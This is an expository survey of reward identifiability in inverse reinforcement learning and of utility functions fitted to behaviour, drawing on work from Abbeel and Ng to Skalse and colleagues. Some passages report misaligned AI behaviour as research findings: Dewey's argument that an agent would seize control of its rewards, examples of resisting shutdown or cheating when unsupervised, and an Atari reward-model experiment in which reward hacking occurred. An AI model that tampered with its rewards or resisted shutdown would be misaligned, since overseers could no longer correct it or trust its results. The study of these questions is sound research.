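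Their algorithm keeps a list of policies, beginning with an arbitrary one. In each round it finds the weights of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. If that margin is at most some small ε, it stops. Otherwise it adds the optimal policy for those weights to the list and repeats. At the end, some mixture of the policies on the list has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. The values of the mixture and the expert therefore differ by at most ε for any weights of length at most 1, including the true weights, whatever they are.

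In the two-state environment, let the features indicate which state the agent is in. The expert's policy, "go to 1", has feature expectations (0.5, 1.5). Suppose the algorithm starts from "go to 0", which has feature expectations (1.5, 0.5). The widest margin is then √2 (about 1.41), at weights proportional to (−1, 1). The optimal policy for these weights is "go to 1", so the learner now matches the expert and the widest possible margin falls to 0. Any weights (x, y) with y ≥ x attain this margin, including zero weights, so the reward is as undetermined as it was under Ng and Russell's condition.

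Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward. It estimates the expert's feature expectations from data, but the designer chooses the features, the limit on the length of the weight vector and the rule of seeking the widest margin.

The choice of features can greatly affect how many demonstrations a learner needs. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng used a grid of 128 × 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks with one feature each. Moves failed 30% of the time, and on average about one block in ten carried a reward. Their algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, because it had only 64 weights to fit. A learner that copied the expert's action in squares it had seen and moved at random elsewhere needed far more demonstrations, since it had to learn each square separately.

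They also tried a driving simulator, in which a car travels at 25 metres per second on a three-lane highway and overtakes slower traffic. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The learned driving looked like the demonstration in all five styles. For the collision-seeking driver, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 in the learned policy. The feature's weight was 0.234, compared with −0.077 for a driver who avoided collisions.

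Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, though their theory guarantees nothing about them. The weights for the fifth style would suggest preferences that nobody had demonstrated if they were read as the driver's goals. This driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left and −0.51 for the right. But the driver spent no time in either outer lane, so the demonstration gives no reason to think the right lane was worse than the left. Collisions got a small positive weight, 0.009, although the driver was supposed to be indifferent to them.

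### Margins that grow with the difference

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006), made the required margin depend on how much a rival policy differs from the demonstrated one. Fischer explains that the demonstrated path must score better than any other by at least a "loss" that the designer defines. The method looks for the smallest weights that meet this requirement. For the loss, IISc suggests, for example, counting the states in which the two policies prescribe different actions.

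With this loss, "go to 1" must beat "go to 0" by at least 2, and "stay" and "swap" by at least 1 each. It leads "go to 0" by y − x and the other two by half that, so all three requirements reduce to y − x ≥ 2. The reward with the smallest sum of squares that meets them is (−1, 1), the same as Ng and Russell's answer with R_max = 1. Here, though, the loss determines the reward's size, so doubling the loss would give (−2, 2) for the same behaviour.

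The zero reward fails these requirements because all its margins are 0. Because real demonstrations are imperfect, the method allows a reward to fall short of the requirements but penalizes the shortfall, and the size of the penalty affects the answer. With a penalty of 1 per unit of shortfall, the total of squared rewards and penalty is smallest at (−0.5, 0.5). As the penalty per unit approaches zero, so does the reward. Fischer adds that the method often fails when the demonstrated behaviour is far from optimal, because there may be no reward that makes that behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

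Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with the expert's actions to compute a probability distribution over rewards, instead of searching for a single best one. The expert's actions can then count against a constant reward if the analyst assumes that an indifferent agent picks at random. For example, if the expert chooses the same one of two actions ten times, those choices have a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, under a constant reward. Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method of 2008 also treats the agent's choices as random, with better paths more likely. The evidence against the constant reward depends on the assumption about how an indifferent agent behaves, since an optimal agent with nothing to gain could also take the same action every time.

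## Utility functions over whole histories, 2010 to 2018

Some behaviour is not optimal for any interesting reward function on states, or even on states and actions. One example is the expert who chased a moving target in Zhu and colleagues' grid. But if the objective can score complete histories, every deterministic agent is uniquely optimal for some objective, in every environment.

### Dewey's construction

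Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, examined several designs for extremely intelligent agents, all derived from AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It gets its rewards from the environment, and Dewey argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent of this kind would try to take control of its rewards. One alternative, the observation-utility maximiser, or O-maximiser, has its own utility function over histories and picks actions to maximise expected utility.

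A draft of the paper explains that O-maximisers have no characteristic behaviour because any agent can be written as one. For a deterministic agent A, let the utility of a complete history be 1 if every action in it is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise.

A maximises this utility in every environment. When any agent B acts in an environment, a run has utility 1 if B always acts as A would have, and 0 otherwise. B's expected utility is therefore the probability that B never departs from A. For A itself this probability is 1, so no agent can have a higher expected utility.

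The argument does not use the transition probabilities, the discount factor or the Markov property. It holds even if the environment is random or partly hidden and the agent is badly mistaken about it, because A expects a utility of 1 whatever it believes. A's actual behavior is also uniquely optimal, since B reaches 1 only if it is certain to act exactly as A would.

Under this utility function, a single wrong action makes the total 0 whatever happens next. Every continuation is then equally good, so the agent has no reason to go back to acting like A. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) uses a utility function that gives 1 for each action that matches A's. With a discount factor of 0.5, a wrong action on the first step reduces the highest possible total from 2 to 1, and the agent can still get that 1 by acting like A from then on.

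The draft was in circulation by April 2011. Readers noticed that what appeared to be a later version left the proof out.

### The dispute over what the proof shows

On 25 April 2011, Tyler (2011) recommended the paper *Learning What to Value* in a Usenet thread of the same name, calling it one of the most important he had seen lately on machine intelligence. Curt Welch replied the same day that the distinction between O-maximisers and reward maximisers would disappear once somebody built the machine. Welch argued that one part of the hardware would have to calculate the utility and another would choose actions to maximise it, so a clever enough machine would tamper with the calculation. Tyler also thought tampering likely unless the designers took special care. But he saw some difference between the two designs, because designers can build a goal into an O-maximiser, whereas an agent that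 receives rewards from outside has to work out the goal from the signal.

Dewey's construction exposes a gap in Welch's argument. A machine that never does anything maximises the utility function the construction assigns to it, yet tampers with nothing. So a machine whose behaviour maximises a utility function need not tamper. Welch also needs the premise that the machine chooses its actions for their effect on the output of its own calculator.

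Commenters on LessWrong had a longer dispute about whether it makes sense to speak of people as having utility functions. It took place under *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, a post about estimating the value of reducing existential risk. Those who thought it does make sense cited Dewey's proof. They argued that any agent a computer could in principle simulate has a utility function, even if the agent spends its time running in circles or burning money.

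A critic compared this construction to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The utility function assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, so an observer cannot use it to predict what the agent will do. The agent does not use it to choose either, because the constructed maximiser runs the original agent, A, labels the resulting action 1 and performs it. The defenders replied that an O-maximiser assigns a utility to every available action and takes the action with the highest utility, which is all that the definition requires. They added that one can discard the original agent once the maximiser exists.

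Both sides described the machine correctly. Suppose it has ten available actions. To score them, it runs a copy of A's program to determine which action A would take, gives that action 1 and the other nine 0, and takes the action with the 1. The machine can work without the original agent but not without its program, which settles the choice before the scoring begins. The proof shows that the agent and some maximiser behave identically, but not how the agent decides.

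A utility function is informative when it is much simpler than the behaviour it explains. "Win the game" is three words long, but together with the rules of chess and enough computation, it identifies good moves in positions that nobody has analysed. Dewey's utility function is not simpler than the behaviour it explains, because writing it down requires a full description of A.

What the utility function is about also matters. One critic gave the example of cat, a Unix program that copies its input to its output. A utility function that assigns 1 to correct copying fits cat perfectly, but it concerns the contents of a computer's memory, so it gives no reason to expect cat to break out of its computer to get more processing power.

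### Rewarding only what happened

The critic also objected that one can calculate such a utility function only in hindsight. This is true of a cruder version than Dewey's, which gives 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to all others. That version requires only a record of what happened, which is often all an observer has. Dewey's version can be calculated beforehand by anyone who has A's program, since they can work out what A would do after any history.

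Suppose an agent in the two-state environment starts in state 1 and takes action 1 ten times, so it remains there. The policies "go to 1" and "stay" would both produce this record whenever the run starts in state 1. Half of all runs start there, so both policies have an expected utility of 0.5, and no policy can do better. The table compares this with Dewey's utility function for "stay".

| Policy | 1 for the recorded history only | Dewey's utility for "stay" |
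|---|---|---|
| go to 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| go to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| stay | 0.5 | 1 |
| swap | 0 | 0 |

The policies "go to 1" and "stay" take opposite actions in state 0, but the single-history utility cannot distinguish them there because it assigns zero to every run that starts in state 0. The observed run is compatible with all 1,024 possible sequences of ten actions from that state. Dewey's utility distinguishes the two policies because it specifies what the agent would have done from state 0, which an observer who has seen only the one run does not know.

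### Policies that depend on memory

Under a policy called "linger" in the same environment, the agent alternates between staying in its current state for one step and moving to the other state, starting with a stay. The agent's action in state 0 depends on whether it has just arrived, which the state does not record.

No reward on states and actions can make "linger" uniquely optimal. Under such a reward, the most reward an agent can still get from a state does not depend on how it got there. If an optimal policy takes different actions in the same state after two histories that can both occur, those actions must be equally good there. A policy that always takes one of them in that state is then also optimal, so no policy that depends on memory in this way can be uniquely optimal. "Linger" takes both actions in both states, so only a trivial reward of this kind makes it optimal.

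The visit counts lead to the same conclusion. Starting from step 0, "Linger" stays at even steps, for a discounted total of 4/3, and moves at odd steps, for a total of 2/3. Because the start is random, both totals divide equally between the two states. A policy without memory that stays with probability 2/3 and moves with probability 1/3 at every step has exactly the same visit counts, so the two policies have the same value under every reward on states and actions.

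Dewey's utility function easily distinguishes the two policies. "Linger" has an expected utility of 1. Over ten steps, the random policy has to choose correctly at five steps where "linger" stays and five where it moves, which has a probability of (2/3)⁵ × (1/3)⁵, or about 1 in 1,845.

The modeller can also get the same result without scoring histories. If the state includes a record of whether the agent has just arrived, "linger" no longer depends on memory, and a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes makes it uniquely optimal. Whether a policy needs a reward on histories thus depends on what the modeller includes in the state. At the extreme, the state contains the whole history, and an action-matching reward then works for any deterministic agent.

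### Random policies

Dewey's definition requires the agent A to take one definite action after each history. For an agent that tosses coins, the closest equivalent assigns utility 1 to a history if the agent might have taken every action in it. The agent then has an expected utility of 1, but so does every policy that takes only actions the agent might take. For example, an agent that always takes action 1 in state 0 and tosses a coin in state 1 has the same expected utility as the policies "go to 1" and "swap". If the agent has a full-support policy, which gives every action a positive probability, all histories score 1 and the utility function is trivial.

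No utility function on histories makes an agent that really randomises uniquely optimal. Suppose the agent tosses all its coins before it starts and then follows the instructions they select. Each set of instructions is a deterministic policy, and the agent's expected utility is the average over these policies. An average cannot be higher than all the numbers in it, so at least one of the deterministic policies does at least as well as the random one. If a coin toss decides between a history worth 5 and one worth 3, the agent's expected utility is 4, and it would do better by always choosing the first. If both are worth 4, tossing the coin is optimal, but so is always picking either history.

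Most software does not randomise in this sense, because it uses a pseudo-random generator, which calculates its numbers from a starting value called the seed. With the seed fixed, the program is deterministic, so Dewey's proof applies to it. But an observer who doesn't know the seed cannot write down the utility function.

### Describing the options more finely

A simple example from the LessWrong discussions, adapted here to use fruit, shows why it matters what a utility function is defined over. At each step, a chooser is offered two of three fruits. It takes an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. If utility depends only on the fruit, these choices can each be uniquely optimal only if an apple is worth more than a banana, a banana more than a cherry, and a cherry more than an apple, which is impossible.

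The conflict disappears if the utility function can distinguish "an apple when the alternative was a banana" from "an apple when the alternative was a cherry", because the apple the chooser takes and the apple it leaves then count as different outcomes. This works for any cycle, since to reveal one the chooser must take some outcome on one occasion and reject it on another. If the description of each outcome includes the offer it came from, no outcome appears in two different offers, so no sequence of choices can contain a cycle. If the chooser decides differently when it gets the same offer again, the description can include the date as well. Dewey's utility function goes further and includes the whole history.

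The chooser can still lose money after the outcomes are redescribed. Suppose it starts with a banana and pays a penny for each swap it prefers, trading the banana for an apple, the apple for a cherry and the cherry for a banana. It ends up with the banana it started with and three pennies fewer. Dewey's utility function gives this sequence a 1 because it is what the chooser does. Anyone who calls this loss a mistake has to appeal to something other than that utility function.

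Forbidding all reference to circumstances would not be sensible either. Someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich may well prefer jam next without being inconsistent, so a useful theory has to allow some distinctions and rule out others.

Philosophers call this the problem of how finely to individuate outcomes, and John Broome illustrates it with a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down a mountaineering trip to stay at home. His preferences form a cycle unless staying at home after turning down mountaineering counts as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

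Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, in which case Maurice is consistent. If turning down a banana makes an apple no better or worse, the two apples count as the same outcome and the fruit chooser is inconsistent. This limit gives the theory content, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, and consistency alone cannot supply that judgement.

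Those who want to avoid such judgements could look at what the agent cares about. If Maurice also goes to some trouble to avoid looking like a coward in other parts of his life, the distinction is plausibly his own and not one the theorist added to save the theory. This approach needs evidence from outside the choices in dispute, and it assumes that the theorist does not redescribe those other choices in the same way.

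The shopper whose purchases failed Afriat's test would pass if a bundle counted as a different good whenever prices changed, but economists normally refuse to describe goods this way.

*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of a philosophy book, describes a similar problem for an agent's ends. Suppose someone with a coherent set of ends pursues something that seems to conflict with them. A defender of the model can reply that this new end must have been of overriding importance, so pursuing it promotes the whole set after all. But then every action rearranges the agent's priorities to fit that action, and the demand for coherence is vacuous. The defender could also reply that the end is not really the agent's own and that pursuing it was not a genuine action. This saves the demand by excluding the cases that would violate it.

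### Choosing the acceptable histories first

Dewey started with an agent and derived the set of histories to reward, whereas Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, started with the histories. They studied how to build agents that behave as their users intend, and they credit Dewey with the first formal treatment of this problem. They proposed training a reward model to learn what a user wants from the user's feedback on an agent's behaviour, and training the agent to maximise the model's rewards.

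To show that a suitable reward could exist, Leike and colleagues let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves acceptably, without, for example, resisting shutdown or cheating when unsupervised. They claim that if H is not empty, there is a reward function for which every optimal policy produces behaviour in H with probability 1. For example, the agent could receive a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H.

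The proof works if some policy is certain to stay in H and an agent that leaves H can't return. The policy that is certain to stay collects every reward on every run, which is the highest possible return. Any policy with some chance of leaving H misses at least one reward on some runs, so its average return is lower. Every optimal policy therefore stays in H. If H contains exactly the histories that agent A could produce, the reward singles out A's behaviour, just as Dewey's utility function does. If H is larger, all policies that are certain to stay in it are optimal. Doing nothing would be optimal if it were acceptable, so H has to exclude useless as well as harmful behaviour.

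It is not quite enough for H to be non-empty, at least if H can be any set of histories. In the two-state environment, let H contain the histories that begin in state 1. A policy cannot affect the starting state, so none stays in H with a probability above 0.5. When no policy is certain to stay in H, an agent maximising this reward may even prefer the wrong plan. Suppose the agent receives its rewards at every step with a discount factor of 0.5. One plan is certain to earn the first reward and then leave H, for a return of 1. Another has a 40% chance of staying in H forever, which is worth 2, and otherwise leaves before the first reward, so its expected return is 0.8. The agent would choose the first plan, although it is certain to end unacceptably. Leike and colleagues presumably have in mind a set H that includes an acceptable response to whatever the agent may observe.

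The reward in the proof is easy to define only because the definition takes H as given, and knowing which histories are acceptable is most of the problem. Leike and colleagues call the example trivial and list further requirements for success in practice. The reward model must be able to represent the reward, learn it from a realistic amount of feedback and apply it correctly to new situations, and the trained agent must come close enough to optimal behaviour. They reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which researchers trained a reward model, froze it and used it to train a new agent. During training, the reward model's score for the agent rose while the agent's actual game score collapsed.

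The approach also assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues compare this to finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but checking a proposed trip is quick. A reward that checks the result can therefore teach an agent to do something that the person who wrote the reward could not have done. Dewey's construction does not satisfy this assumption, because checking an action against its utility function requires running A, and anyone who can run A already has the behaviour.

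Leike and colleagues also define a "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. They describe the recovered function as the one the agent seems to be optimising. But many reward functions fit any given policy, so the size of the gap depends on the rule for choosing among them. If the rule permits rewards on whole histories, Dewey's utility function is one candidate for any deterministic agent. Comparing the reward model with that function amounts to comparing the model with the agent's own behaviour.

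## Leaving the agent's beliefs or competence open, 2015 to 2018

Every construction so far chooses a reward or utility function to fit the behaviour. An observer can also explain the behaviour by keeping the reward fixed and adjusting what the agent believes about its environment, or by allowing any reward and adjusting how well the agent pursues it. Restricting the reward does little to rule out these explanations.

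### A belief that punishes every deviation

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, the theoretical agent behind Dewey's designs. AIXI begins with a prior that gives every computable environment some positive probability, and updates these probabilities as it acts. Its rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, come from the environment, so nobody can tailor them to the behaviour. But the prior depends on the programming language (formally, the universal Turing machine) used to describe the environments, and that choice is open.

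Leike and Hutter make AIXI follow almost any policy π by choosing its prior. Their "dogmatic prior" puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation.

A small version works in the two-state environment. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in state 1, so "go to 1" is the best policy. The agent believes with probability p that any departure from "swap" will stop all later rewards, and otherwise believes that the environment is normal. If it is in state 1 and keeps following "swap", its future rewards are worth 1/3. If it stays in state 1, they are worth 1 in the normal environment and 0 in the other, so their expected value is 1 − p. "Swap" is therefore better in state 1 whenever p is above 2/3, and in state 0 it is better in both environments. The two environments look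 identical to an agent that always swaps, so p never changes and the agent never discovers its mistake.

The general proof uses the same comparison. Let ξ be the agent's original mixture of environments and ν the version with the punishment. The new prior weights ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to a small ε, and these weights stay the same while the agent follows π. Values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Following π has the same value under ν as under ξ. A deviation has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under the new prior is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If following π has a value greater than ε, the action that π prescribes is uniquely optimal.

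The theorem has three conditions: π must be computable, the agent must have followed it so far, and continuing must be worth more than ε under the original mixture. "Go to 0" fails the last condition once the agent is in state 0. The policy gets no reward from then on, so the agent loses nothing by leaving, and no p below 1 will make it stay. AIXI's mixture always includes some environments that give reward later, so a small enough ε can keep AIXI on π for any chosen number of steps. If only rewards within a fixed number of steps count, Leike and Hutter can find a suitable prior for every policy, computable or not. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself, by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes deviation from π.

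The threat fails against an agent that cares only about its next reward. Leike and Hutter also note that Bayesian agents eventually do well in ergodic MDPs, provided that they look further and further ahead. In an ergodic MDP the agent can get from any state to any other, so no single mistake can deprive it of all future reward. The claim that behaviour is optimal therefore becomes more informative when the observer restricts what the agent may believe, just as it does when the observer restricts the reward.

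Like Dewey's utility function, which requires a description of A, the dogmatic prior requires a description of π when written in the original language. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translations between the agent's language and a reference language, but conclude that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference language.

### When every policy counts as optimal

A prior can make every policy optimal, just as a trivial reward can. Leike and Hutter construct such an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares about only m steps. If the agent has two actions, it believes that a hidden string of m random bits determines the steps at which the environment will reverse its action. All strings are equally likely, so each action has the same expected result. Past reversals don't help the agent predict later ones, because the bits are independent.

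Pareto optimality compares policies in each environment separately, so it needs no prior over environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Marcus Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but every other policy is also Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments.

To see why, suppose another policy does better than π in some environment. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Consider an environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. Here π does better, so the other policy is not at least as good as π in every environment. A program for this environment has to store only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable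 even if π is not.

The proof requires a class of environments that includes, for each rival policy, one in which π does better. In the two-state environment with a reward for state 1, "go to 0" is worse than "go to 1".

### Trading beliefs against utilities

Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour may not reveal how much of it is explained by beliefs and how much by utilities. *Policy Alignment*, a LessWrong post, notes that giving an event a very low probability leads to the same choices as caring very little about what happens if it occurs. The post credits this discovery to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker.

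Suppose a man leaves his umbrella at home because he thinks the chance of rain is 10%. He would make the same choice if he thought the chance was 50%, but his utilities in rainy weather were one fifth as large and his utilities in dry weather were 1.8 times as large. Each product of probability and utility would be unchanged, so he would rank all his plans in the same order. An observer who sees only his choices cannot tell whether he expects dry weather or doesn't much mind getting wet. This works only if his utility function may depend directly on the weather. If getting wet mattered by a fixed, known amount, his choices would reveal something about his beliefs.

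The post concludes that a machine meant to help someone need not separate the two, because it could choose the actions the person would want it to take, given the person's own beliefs. A commenter objected that a machine that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner would disapprove because they don't know that it knows the numbers.

### Planners and compatible pairs

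People also make mistakes, so their behaviour may be far from the best way to get what they want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes optimal behaviour would conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and be late. Shah and colleagues cite Paul Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, which they date to 2015, for the point that behaviour always has alternative explanations.

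Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, fix an environment and represent the agent's competence by a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows the environment and the complete policy, so further observation cannot narrow down the compatible pairs.

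Without restrictions on the planner, every reward is compatible with every policy, because a planner can return π whatever reward it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs that anyone can construct from the policy alone. The first three rows of the table show these pairs for "swap", and the fourth gives a more ordinary explanation of the same behaviour.

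| Planner | Reward | Value of "swap" | Best policy for this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| picks the best policy | 1 for each action "swap" takes, otherwise 0 | 2, the highest | swap |
| returns "swap" for any reward | 0 everywhere | 0, like all policies | any |
| picks the worst policy | −1 for each action "swap" takes, otherwise 0 | −2, the lowest | stay |
| chooses well in state 0 and badly in state 1 | 1 in state 1 | 1, where 1.5 is possible | go to 1 |

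Armstrong and Mindermann use a "greedy" planner, which maximises only the immediate reward, but for an action-matching reward it gives the same result as perfect planning.

All four pairs predict the same behaviour, but they imply different ways to help the agent, as the last column shows. Depending on the pair, a helper would copy the agent, take any action, do the opposite of what the agent does, or correct its mistake in state 1.

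The helper also cannot find a compromise policy that is safe under every reward. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy, some reward makes it lose at least half of the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, the largest possible loss is 4. Suppose the helper tosses a fair coin at every step, and the true reward is 1 for each action "swap" takes and −1 for every other action. The helper's total reward then averages 0 when 2 was possible, so it loses 2, half of the maximum.

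### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three degenerate pairs are within a constant c of the simplest compatible pair in complexity, which they measure by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair (its Kolmogorov complexity). Preferring the simplest explanation therefore may not rule out the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived.

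The proof converts any compatible pair into a degenerate one in two steps. A short program first recovers the policy π by applying the pair's planner to its reward. Another short program can then build each degenerate pair from π, for example by combining a planner that always returns π with a zero reward. If the conversion takes c bits in total, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than any compatible pair, including the simplest.

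The strength of this result depends on c, and Armstrong and Mindermann give no number for it. They call a language reasonable if the conversions are short in it, but acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the intended pair. Even a modest c can matter, because a simplicity prior typically halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits is a factor of about a million. The theorem is almost uninformative for "swap", since the policy consists of two binary choices and all four pairs in the table may well be within c of each other. It matters more for a human, whose policy takes far more bits to describe than the conversions do.

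The theorem also sets no lower limit on the complexity of the intended pair, the one that fits human judgement about what a person wants and where the person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, on informal grounds, that this complexity is well above the minimum. The intended pair would have to specify the size of every bias and account, for example, for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, between individuals, and within the same individual over time. The intended pair would therefore contain information that is missing from the policy.

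Critics replied that the argument would count equally against physics. One can also divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in degenerate ways, such as with a "law" that lists all events. Physicists don't worry about this, presumably because the shortest description of the events uses something like the real laws. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour likewise computes what the person wants and how to get it, the intended pair may be about as simple as the degenerate ones.

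That reply might protect the intended pair from the conjecture, but the pair would still be tied with its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann show that reversing the signs of both planner and reward gives a compatible pair of comparable complexity. A program that searches for the lowest value is as short as one that searches for the highest, so simplicity gives no reason to think that people pursue their goals rather than the opposite. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that such ties do no harm in physics, because a physicist can use either of two theories that make identical predictions. A helper, however, might act in opposite ways depending on which of two pairs with identical predictions it used.

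Changing the measure of simplicity does little to rule out degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting running time as well as length, but a planner that returns π without reading the reward runs about as fast as π itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's still allows the action-matching reward. If the planner and the reward must be about equally complex, one can meet that requirement by dividing the states into two groups and using a different degenerate pair in each.

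Observation alone cannot supply assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, so these have to be added. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. People often agree about each other's goals and errors, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* argues that we attribute preferences to people so that we can satisfy them, and contrasts this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we treat something as a rational agent in order to predict it.

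How an agent reaches its decisions may provide some further evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but a program for the first plan would calculate the odds from the cards and call when they favour her, while a program for the second would study Bob and call when the odds are against her. Telling the programs apart requires knowing what their variables stand for, which is much harder to work out in a human brain.

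### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn a demonstrator's planner and reward together. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. That assumption cannot rule out a demonstrator that minimises the opposite reward, because it could do so in every environment. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the true rewards for some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

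When the rewards for some tasks were known, they trained the network to imitate the demonstrator's planning on those tasks, then froze it and searched for rewards that explained the demonstrator's behaviour on the others. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjusted it and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

The demonstrators were simulated agents in random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares carrying positive or negative rewards. One agent was optimal and five had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence that moves would succeed. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose better actions with higher probability. Methods that needed rewards received them for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. For each inferred reward, Shah and colleagues computed the best policy and measured what percentage of the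 maximum true reward it collected.

| Method | Average over 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| learned planner, starting from optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 |
| network that assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 |
| learned planner, neither assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| exact planner that assumes optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 |

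When all methods used the same kind of network, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network was only an approximate planner, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from this approximation outweighed the gain from learning the biases. Their detailed results only partly support this conclusion. The exact planner did better than the learned ones on all six demonstrators without noise, including the five biased ones. But with the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, it collected 8.7%, compared with 91.4% for the planner learned from known rewards.

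The row with neither assumption shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The method predicted actions well in new environments even though the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. When the experimenters moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the same method when it started from an optimal planner.

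In an interview with Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Shah said he could not formally define what it means to plan "in the same way". A single planner can contain separate instructions for every environment, so in practice the experiment relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. Filan suggested paying real people in lottery tickets so that their rewards would be known. Two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected utility, but this solution still assumes something about how people plan. Shah had also come to doubt that this line of work would matter much for making advanced AI safe, although he thought that such systems would have to account for human biases at some point.

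Other researchers specify the form of the planner in advance. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models an agent that plans a little, acts and then plans again, which lets them infer goals even from plans that fail. An observer who knows an agent's bias can sometimes learn more from that agent than from a rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever the rewards nearby are worth, so its behaviour reveals nothing about them. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

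## Limits on what the reward may depend on, 2021 to 2022

Letting the agent's beliefs or competence vary makes its behaviour even easier to explain. In 2021 and 2022, several researchers instead assumed a finite MDP and an agent that knows the MDP and plans perfectly, then asked what rewards can achieve. The answer depends on whether the reward may vary with the action and whether the designer wants more than a single best policy.

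### An action-matching reward for any policy

Skalse and colleagues prove that every policy on states is optimal for some reward on states and actions. For a policy π, one such reward is 0 for any action that π might take in the current state and −1 for any other action. They present this result as a counterpart to that of Leike and colleagues, which needed rewards on histories.

Since every reward is 0 or −1, no policy has a value above 0. The policy π never takes a penalised action, so its value is 0 and it is optimal. The value of any other policy is minus the expected discounted number of times it takes an action that π would never take.

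In the two-state environment, the reward for "swap" penalises staying in either state. "Stay" is penalised at every step, so its value is −2. "Go to 0" also has a value of −2 if it starts in state 0, but its value is −1 if it starts in state 1, because the penalties begin one step later. Its average value is therefore −1.5, and by symmetry so is that of "go to 1". "Swap" is never penalised, so its value is 0.

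If π is deterministic, the reward penalizes every action except the one π takes in each state. A policy that departs from π at step t with probability p > 0 therefore loses at least pγᵗ of value. Skalse and colleagues conclude that π is the only optimal policy, which is right if π reaches every state or if "optimal" means best from every state.

Like Dewey's utility function, the construction works less well for random policies, and for a full-support policy its reward is zero everywhere. No other reward would do better, because the geometry of visit counts means that a full-support policy is optimal only under trivial rewards.

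### The geometry of visit counts

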